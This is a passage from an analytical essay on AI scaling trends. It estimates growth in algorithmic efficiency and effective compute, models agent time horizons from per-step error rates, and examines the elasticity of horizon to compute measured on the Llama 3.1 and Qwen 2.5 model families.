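where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because models take several tests and tests have many takers, the fit can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on the same scale even if no single benchmark distinguishes both. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach.

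The next step separates the contribution of compute from that of better methods:

$$c = k \ln C + b$$

Here *C* is training compute, *k* is the capability gained from more compute with methods held fixed, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes made with the same methods and data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough results, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points of capability.

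Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 points a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is the central estimate of the yearly efficiency gain. The loss-based estimate is a factor of about 3 a year. In orders of magnitude, the two rates are 0.78 and 0.48 a year.

The estimate depends heavily on *k*, since a lower *k* means that compute accounts for less of the progress and methods for more. The three families gave very different results.

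| Model family | Value of *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be 4× to 5× a year, not far above the loss-based one. They also calculated the gain for the models with the best methods at each date, which need not be the most capable models, and got 9× a year (range 3× to 40×).

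Benchmark scores can also rise when models use more inference compute to work through a problem before answering, as reasoning models do. Every model in this data that advanced the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The calculation has no separate term for the added inference compute and counts it as better methods, so part of the sixfold gain falls outside effective compute as defined here. The rest still includes reinforcement learning and better data, which the loss-based estimate mostly misses, so the rate that matters for recent agents probably lies between the two estimates.

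### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this experimentally. The team replaced modern components of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most individual modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

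Combining improvements also gave less than the product of their separate gains. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard type of network before transformers, while the product was 21.7. Even including other innovations from published research, the team could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scales. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly weak result, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The team found another scale-dependent gain in the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla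 study of 2022 found that training data should grow as fast as model size. The difference between these two approaches matters more in larger runs.

The team accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating the measured curves across many orders of magnitude. There is strong evidence that transformers' advantage grows with scale within the tested range, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

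If this account is right, compute growth caused much of the measured growth in efficiency. Developers who had kept training at 2017 scale would have gained far less from the same discoveries, a point that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also makes. Multiplying compute by efficiency still gives a usable total for past years, because frontier developers did scale up. If compute growth slows, efficiency growth might slow too, even if researchers keep making discoveries at the same rate.

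It also makes the historical rate of 3 times a year a weak guide to efficiency growth after 2023. By then every leading developer was using transformers and had adopted the Chinchilla correction or something better. Making a transformer larger still increases its measured efficiency advantage over an LSTM, but gives it no advantage over a 2023 transformer of the same design. Efficiency gains since then had to come from other improvements, such as better data and reinforcement learning.

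### Why catch-up rates are higher

Some estimates are much higher than 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combined Epoch AI's training compute estimates with capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025.

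Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some early models, such as Grok 3 and the Llama models, used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities, so later models could beat them easily and progress looked faster than it was at the developers with the best methods. Without those models, the rate was still 16 to 26 times a year at several capability levels, so this can't be the whole explanation. Later models may also do better because their developers trained more directly for the benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into the training data.

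The catch-up rate is the wrong rate for the time horizon trend, regardless of who is right about these models. A developer catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and the small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to produce the stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. The agents that set time horizon records are at the frontier, and there is usually no stronger public model to distill them from.

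Falling prices are also a poor guide to growth in effective compute, because a model can become much cheaper to run without becoming any cheaper to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, estimates efficiency gains in inference from the falling cost of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

### Combined growth

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, the middle of Epoch AI's earlier range, and efficiency grows 3 times a year, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude. If efficiency instead grows 6 times a year, effective compute grows 27 times, or 1.43 orders of magnitude. Using Epoch AI's latest figure of 5 times a year for training compute would add 0.05 orders of magnitude to each result.

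Kaplan's statement does not require a much lower total for recent models. If a model used less compute than outsiders thought and is just as capable, its methods must be better than they thought. So even if training compute grew only 1.7 times a year, as in the comparison of GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.6, it would be a mistake to combine that growth with a threefold efficiency gain, which would give just 0.71 orders of magnitude a year.

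In Ho and colleagues' equation the two corrections cancel exactly. Effective compute is the amount that would produce a given capability with the old methods, so its growth is the growth of capability divided by *k*. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, and

$$\frac{0.55}{0.168 \times \ln 10} \approx 1.42$$

orders of magnitude a year. No estimate of a closed model's training compute appears in this calculation, because *k* comes from the Llama families, whose sizes and amounts of training data Meta published. If the total is 1.42 and training compute contributed only 0.24, efficiency contributed 1.18, or about 15 times a year, which would be 83% of the total. That would fit Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses a share of 60 to 80% for algorithms. With the standard figures of 4.5 and 6 times a year,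 the share is 54%.

The total still depends on *k*. It would be 1.2 orders of magnitude a year with the Llama 2 value and 2.0 with the Llama 3.1 value. It is also less independent of the time horizon than a count of operations would be, because Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of a model's horizon well (R² = 0.85). Dividing horizon growth by this total therefore partly compares two measures of the same progress. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5 times a year is unsuitable because they inferred it from the horizon trend itself.

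The low case below combines the bottom of Epoch AI's interval with the loss-based efficiency estimate after Whitfill's correction. The high case combines the top of the interval with the ninefold annual growth that Ho and colleagues found for the best methods. Of the two central cases, the loss-based one is better for comparisons with the horizon trend up to about 2024, and the benchmark-based one is better for later years, when reinforcement learning contributed more.

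The high estimate of effective compute growth is almost twice the low one, while the 95% confidence interval on the original horizon trend spans a factor of 1.4. The range for effective compute reflects a choice between methods that disagree and, unlike the confidence interval, has no statistical meaning.

| Case | Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
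|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4× | 2× | 8× | 0.90 |
| Central, efficiency from loss | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 1.13 |
| Central, efficiency from benchmarks | 4.5× | 6× | 27× | 1.43 |
| High | 6× | 9× | 54× | 1.73 |

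## The gain from compute when algorithms are held fixed

Compute has grown while methods have improved, but comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way isolates the effect of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is then constant, so the slope of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales is the horizon elasticity. Whitfill and colleagues measured a slope of about 0.45 for two families of models. A simple model of how agents fail helps explain why a stable slope should exist and how large it might be.

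### From errors per step to a time horizon

Suppose a task has *n* steps and an agent fails each one with probability *ε*. The steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *q* and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

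where the approximation holds for small *ε*. Since ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 0.8 is −0.22, the horizon is about 0.69/*ε* steps at 50% success and 0.22/*ε* at 80%. An agent that fails 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps and an 80% horizon of 22. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% makes both ten times longer. If a typical step takes a person the same time in short and long tasks, horizons in minutes change by the same factor.

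*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the horizon grows exponentially. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a one-step test, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

The steps don't have to be equal or even clearly defined. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

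Compute enters through the error rate. If *ε* falls as a power of training compute, so that *ε* = *c* · *C*^(−*a*), then

$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{c}\, C^{a}$$

and the horizon elasticity is *a*, the same exponent with the opposite sign. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, each tenfold increase doubles the horizon. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give this as a simple explanation for why the time horizon would follow a power law in compute.

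### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The model can be tested without knowing the error rate *ε*, because *ε* cancels when the 50% horizon is divided by the 80% horizon. The ratio should be 0.69/0.22, or 3.1, for every agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's study, reports a ratio of roughly five.

Ord originally thought the data were close enough to a constant failure rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For the six agents Ord checked, an exponential curve also fitted the success rates about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. But a typical ratio of five across many models is harder to attribute to noise. Success falls more gradually with task length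 than it would under a single constant failure rate.

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had abandoned the constant rate for this reason. The replacement is a Weibull curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

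Here *λ* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and *k* sets its shape. The failure rate is constant when *k* = 1 and declines during the task when *k* is below 1. In fits to METR's data, *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 implies that the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, while a ratio of five corresponds to a *k* of 0.7. As models improved, *λ* grew and *k* hardly changed, which is consistent with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

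The same pattern could also arise if every task has a constant failure rate per minute, but that rate is higher on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of all tasks and five hours on the rest. Averaged over both kinds, its success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about seven minutes and to 50% at about 36 minutes, a ratio of about five. As tasks get longer, the agent's remaining successes come mostly from the easier tasks, so its failure rate per minute appears to decline.

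Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve alone can't show whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Whenever the 50% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at least four times the 80% horizon, exactly that curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with different but constant failure rates, or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. The measured ratio therefore rules out a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show that agents get more reliable during a task.

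Repeated runs provide more information, because differences in difficulty make runs of the same task more likely to have the same result. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be, so tasks clearly differ in more than length.

Zhao used this agreement to estimate how failures build up once difficulty is accounted for. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice on a task is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. For the median model on Time Horizon 1.1, succeeding twice was only as hard as succeeding once on a task about 1.6 times as long. This corresponds to a *k* of about 1.5, so the risk of failure grows faster than task length, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. The evidence is weak, because when Zhao kept only tasks with measured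 human times, the results for all ten of the strongest models were compatible with a constant rate.

This disagreement matters for the elasticity. If the accumulated risk of failure grows as *t*^*k*, halving that risk at every length multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/*k*), which is 3.2 for *k* = 0.6, 2 for *k* = 1 and 1.6 for *k* = 1.5. The horizon is still a power law in compute, but the elasticity is *a*/*k* instead of *a*. If the tasks are instead a mixture of easy and hard ones, each with a constant failure rate, the elasticity stays at *a*, provided that compute reduces all the failure rates by the same factor.

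### Dependent steps and repaired mistakes

Experiments on artificial tasks show that steps are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them on every turn to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its accuracy fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

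Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and part from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the history, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous total was wrong. This is one reason to expect the independent-steps model to fit recent agents better than those of 2023.

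Reasoning models still don't fail at the same rate throughout a task. Zhao gave one, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. The share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as easy as the first. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

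If longer real tasks also require keeping track of more material, *ε* rises with task length and the horizon grows more slowly than the simple formula implies. However, arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, and METR's data don't show where in a task a run went wrong.

The assumption that any error is fatal is even less realistic. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests and fix it, and so can an agent. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its 50% horizon becomes

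$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon\,(1-r)}$$

If an agent goes from repairing 50% of its errors to repairing 90%, its time horizon becomes five times as long, even if it makes errors just as often.

METR's transcripts suggest that this kind of improvement was important. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that in 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. The two models differ in both methods and compute, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement would have come from compute alone.

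The independent-steps model therefore explains well why small gains in reliability can produce large gains in horizon, but it can't provide the elasticity, which has to be measured on AI models.

### The measurement on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues chose two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, which its developer trained with much the same methods and data. The models' training compute spans about four orders of magnitude.

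Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks rather than by running the models on METR's tasks. They used the method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, working out which horizon would produce each score, based on how long the benchmark's questions take people. They also tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

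This produced 30 data points, to which they fitted

$$\log H = a_{fb} + e \log C$$

where *a*_*fb* is a separate constant for each combination of model family *f* and benchmark *b*, and *e* is a single slope for all of them. The constants absorb differences in training methods and in the difficulty of the benchmarks, leaving the slope to describe what happens when compute rises within a family.

Fitting a single slope also tests the theory behind effective compute. If the horizon depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and follows a power law, a family with better methods should have a higher line with the same slope. The slopes were fairly similar. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation in log horizon within combinations of family and benchmark (a partial R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on parallel lines).

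The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers did not balance model size and training data the same way at every size. Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, which was far more than the smallest model needed to make the best use of its compute.

To correct for this, they used a formula for pretraining loss from the Chinchilla study. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives it as

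$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text, in tokens (words or pieces of words). The first term is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. For each model, Whitfill and colleagues calculated the loss from this formula and then found the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of size and data. That became the model's adjusted compute.

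The adjustment's effect is easiest to see in the Llama models, each of which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Raw compute rises 8.75-fold from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, and 5.8-fold from there to the largest. In adjusted compute, the increases are about 17-fold and 5-fold. The adjustment spreads out the smaller models and moves the two largest slightly closer together. This straightens a line that would otherwise flatten at the top, and raises the R² to 0.949.

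The resulting elasticity is about 0.454. A tenfold increase in training compute, with methods fixed, multiplied the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. Doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much compute. If the same slope held throughout, going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour work week with methods fixed would take about 3,400 times as much compute.

This measurement is closer to an experiment than any comparison of historical trends is, because a developer chose the model sizes and kept most other things the same. Sinha and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models kept their running totals correct for more turns. They did not estimate a slope, because they had at most four sizes per family.

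### Why loss implies a smaller gain

In the independent-steps model, a 2.8-fold gain in horizon requires the error rate to fall by 65% for each tenfold increase in compute. Pretraining loss falls much more slowly.

Fogelson and colleagues connect the two by treating a task as a series of tokens that the model has to get right. Let *L* now stand for the part of the loss above the floor. The model then gets one token right with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*L*), and all *T* tokens right with a probability of *e*^(−*LT*). When *LT* is small, the chance of failure is about *LT*, so it is proportional to *L* for a task of a given length. They note that under Chinchilla scaling, halving *L* takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

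The figure follows from the exponents in the loss formula. When compute is split in the best way between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls with compute to the power

$$\frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154$$

and 2^(1/0.154) is about 90. If this were also the horizon elasticity, a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by only 1.4. The measured elasticity is about three times as high. Put another way, the 90-fold increase in compute that halves the loss above the floor went with nearly eight times the horizon in the Llama and Qwen families, where the simple model implies twice.

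Uncertainty about the loss exponent doesn't explain the mismatch. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted several curves to a single set of training runs. The exponent was 0.044 without a floor on the loss and 0.065 with one. A curve with two regimes gave about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. All of these exponents are lower than Chinchilla's and would make the mismatch larger.

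| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Horizon gain per tenfold compute, if the exponent is the elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.454 | 2.8× |
| Chinchilla loss above the floor (Fogelson and colleagues) | 0.154 | 1.4× |
| Loss in small runs (*Logarithmic-time Schedules*) | 0.115 | 1.3× |
| Loss with a fitted floor (*Logarithmic-time Schedules*) | 0.065 | 1.2× |
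| Loss in large runs (*Logarithmic-time Schedules*) | 0.032 | 1.1× |

A more likely reason is that loss averages over all text, most of which has little to do with completing a task. Predicting which of two synonyms a writer chose counts as much as predicting a variable name in a program. Errors on the tokens that decide whether a program works could fall much faster than the average.

Experiments that skip loss altogether support this. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. When they kept the ratio of data to model size fixed, accuracy *Q* followed

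$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

with different values of *A* and *α* for each benchmark. For larger models held out of the fit, predictions from this equation were off by about 2% on average. Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of more than 6%.

This equation has the same form as the independent-steps model. If a long task consisted of *n* questions like those on a benchmark, the probability of answering them all correctly would be *Q*^*n*, and the 50% horizon would be 0.69/(−ln *Q*) questions. This horizon would grow as *C*^*α*, so the elasticity would be the benchmark's exponent, which need not match the exponent for loss. Different kinds of work could therefore have different elasticities. The exponents also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a general collection of web text, performance on code and mathematics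 stayed at chance.

Agents' ability to recover from errors could account for more of the gap. Suppose a mistake ruins a task only if the agent makes it, fails to notice it, and fails to repair it. If each of these three probabilities fell in proportion to the loss, their product would fall as the cube of the loss, giving an elasticity of 3 × 0.154, or 0.46. This almost exactly matches the measured value, but probably by coincidence, since nobody has shown that the three probabilities fall at this rate. Still, the calculation shows that task completion can improve quickly while text prediction improves slowly.

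A declining failure rate within tasks would help less. With Ord's *k* of 0.6, the loss exponent of 0.154 gives an elasticity of 0.26, or a 1.8-fold gain per tenfold increase in compute. With Zhao's median estimate, the gain would be about 1.3-fold.

The measured elasticity could also be too high, but it is still a better guide to time horizons than the loss exponent because it is based on how well models do tasks. Predicting time horizons from the loss exponent requires assuming an idealised link between predicting tokens and finishing work.

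### Limits of the two-family estimate

The 30 data points come from far fewer models, because each model contributes one point per benchmark. A model that is unusually strong for its size therefore shifts several points at once. This makes the R² of 0.949 weaker evidence than it appears, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. When they used the slope to infer how fast algorithms had improved, the 95% interval was wide, from about 2 to 37 times a year, partly because the slope was uncertain.

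Imputation adds an error that more data points wouldn't remove, because converting a score into a horizon requires an assumption about how steeply success falls with task length. If a benchmark's tasks all take people the same time, and a model family's score rises from 30% to 70% as compute increases, METR's average slope of 0.6 implies that the horizon has risen sevenfold. If the true slope on that benchmark is 0.9, the horizon has risen only 3.7-fold, and the elasticity is a third lower. Some of the imputed horizons also come from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that don't require a model to use tools or recover from a failed attempt.

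Most of the models are small, and both families date from 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. Within the Llama family, more compute meant a larger model trained on the same text. A developer in 2026 might instead use much of a tenfold increase for reinforcement learning, and we can't tell from these data whether that would also multiply the horizon by 2.8.

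Training methods may not have been perfectly constant within each model family. Whitfill and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 because differences in data quality and distillation were minimal. If the smaller models learned from the outputs of larger ones, their time horizons would be longer than their own compute would produce, and the measured gain per tenfold increase in compute would be too low.

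The time horizon levels off at the highest levels of compute, which is the main reason to doubt that the elasticity of 0.454 applies to larger models. Adjusting for compute-optimal training removed only part of this levelling off. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve whose slope could change with compute, the R² rose further, to 0.972, and the slope declined as compute increased. The elasticity of 0.454 is therefore an average over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the next tenfold increase may have multiplied the horizon by less than 2.8 even with the same methods.

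## What the growth rates up to 2024 imply

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as the loss-based estimate suggests, effective compute grew by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year over roughly the same period. The elasticity is then 0.52 / 1.13 = 0.46, so the horizon grew 2.9-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as the benchmark-based estimate suggests, effective compute grew by 1.43 orders of magnitude a year. The elasticity is then 0.36, and the horizon grew 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase.

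Switching to METR's newer task suite changes the two gains only slightly, much less than the choice of efficiency estimate does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that time horizons on that suite doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, or grew by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the two gains become 3.1-fold and 2.5-fold.

The loss-based estimate may be too high. It comes from a regression on historical models, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use more data, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if better methods let developers use less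 data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and the unobserved quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

One comparison suggests that *Algorithmic progress in language models* overestimates the rate of progress. Its exponent relating loss to the amount of data is about 0.04, while experiments with fixed methods put it near 0.37. The regression divides by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. The low case of twofold a year came from dividing the total gain since 2012 by ten. Whitfill's factor of nine is a far larger correction because it applies to the yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale, where it would turn a threefold yearly gain into a 1.13-fold one.

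A rate of 1.13-fold a year is almost certainly too low. At that rate, methods would have improved less than fourfold between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM even in very small models. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

At the other end, Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, when efficiency includes everything developers do after pretraining. That guess describes recent models better than those of 2020. The table varies only efficiency growth, holding horizon growth at 0.52 orders of magnitude a year and training compute growth at 4.5 times a year.

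| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Effective compute, orders per year | Elasticity | Horizon gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | Loss-based growth rate divided by nine (Whitfill) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 5.4× |
| 2× | Loss-based total divided by ten | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.5× |
| 3× | Loss-based estimate | 1.13 | 0.46 | 2.9× |
| 6× | Benchmark-based estimate | 1.43 | 0.36 | 2.3× |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.65 | 0.31 | 2.1× |

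The 2.3-fold figure is probably too low for the years before 2024, because it combines horizon growth from a slow period with an efficiency estimate that includes a faster one. Ho and colleagues found a break in their capability trend in April 2024, with frontier capability rising by 0.35 points a year before it and 0.69 after. The sixfold estimate averages over both periods. Dividing the earlier rate by the same value of *k* gives effective compute growth of about 0.91 orders of magnitude a year, and a 3.7-fold gain in horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute. The break is uncertain, since their method also found accelerations in an average of 38% of simulated series that had none.

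### How much the match with Llama and Qwen proves

With methods held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by 2.8 in the Llama and Qwen families. The historical ratio is 2.9 if efficiency grew threefold a year. These figures agree more closely than the precision of the data justifies. They would match exactly if efficiency grew 3.1-fold a year, but estimates of that rate are far too imprecise to distinguish 3.1 from 3.

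The historical ratio rules out some values. Methods presumably didn't get worse, so effective compute grew at least as fast as training compute, about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. That caps the elasticity at 0.8 and the gain in time horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute at about 6-fold. An elasticity equal to the loss exponent, 0.154, would imply a gain of only 1.4-fold. To produce the observed horizon growth with that elasticity, effective compute would have had to grow by 3.4 orders of magnitude a year. Efficiency would have had to improve about 500-fold a year, far more than any estimate for frontier models.

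The match is decent evidence for a gain between 2-fold and 4-fold, and against the much smaller gain that pretraining loss suggests. It is too imprecise to distinguish a 2.3-fold gain from a 3.5-fold one. Errors could also cancel, because the observed growth would be the same if methods improved sixfold a year and the elasticity was lower at the frontier than in small open models.

### From R&D compute to horizon growth

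A developer can't buy effective compute. It buys chips, and uses some for training and some for experiments that improve its methods. The argument by Whitfill and colleagues that horizon growth follows the growth of this whole budget has four premises:

- The horizon depends only on effective compute.
- Experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.
- Horizon and R&D compute have both grown exponentially.
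- Training and experiments take stable shares of R&D compute.

From the first premise comes the growth equation already used to define the elasticity, in which horizon growth equals *e* times the sum of the growth of training compute *C* and of algorithmic efficiency *A*. For the second they borrow a standard economic model of research, published by Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

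Here *E* is experimental compute, *λ* describes how much faster progress gets when experiments increase, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. That rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } E$$

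The system moves towards this balance by itself. If efficiency grows faster than the balanced rate, *A*^*β* grows faster than *E*^*λ* and progress slows; if efficiency grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at several months. With *λ* equal to 1 and compute growing at OpenAI's past rate, it is about seven months. If compute growth halved, it would be 14 months, so algorithmic progress would keep some of its earlier speed for a year or two after the slowdown.

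If training and experiments take stable shares, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as R&D compute as a whole. Substituting into the growth equation gives

$$\text{growth of } H = e\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of R\&D compute}$$

If both growth rates have been constant, *e* must have been constant too, so the horizon is a power law in effective compute. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth of R&D compute eventually halves the growth of the horizon.

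By the same equation, a tenfold rise in R&D compute raises effective compute by much more than tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues cite a value of about 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With that value, ten times the R&D compute gives ten times the training compute and, once the experiments have produced results, methods that are 10^0.95, or about 9, times as efficient, so effective compute rises 89-fold. With an elasticity of 0.454, the horizon then rises by a factor of 10^(0.454 × 1.95), or 7.7, compared with 2.8 for a tenfold rise in effective compute alone.

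The gain "per tenfold compute" depends on which kind of compute is meant. OpenAI's history gives a still higher figure for R&D compute, roughly 10, because its compute and its agents' horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The difference between 7.7 and 10 is small given the uncertainty in both *e* and *λ*/*β*.

### Objections to the premises

**Horizon depends only on effective compute.** If the savings from better methods grow with scale, there is no single value of *A*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the same series of models can make exponential progress or no progress, depending on which old method it is compared with.

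The objection is weaker for the period the horizon trend covers than for the decade before. METR's series starts with GPT-2, a transformer, so it begins after the largest scale-dependent change in that study, the switch to transformers. The researchers also reverted four parts of a modern transformer to early versions, including its normalisation and its way of encoding word positions. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate in both versions, as it would if the newer parts simply multiplied effective compute. Chinchilla's rebalancing of data and model size falls within the period, but accounts for only a 3.7-fold gain in the researchers' reconstruction. These experiments used tiny models and left out most improvements in data, so they make the premise plausible for architecture but provide little evidence about the rest of training.

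Inference compute is a more serious problem because it can lengthen the horizon without any change in *A* or *C*. But reasoning models arrived only in late 2024, so this problem affects the end of the period more than the rest.

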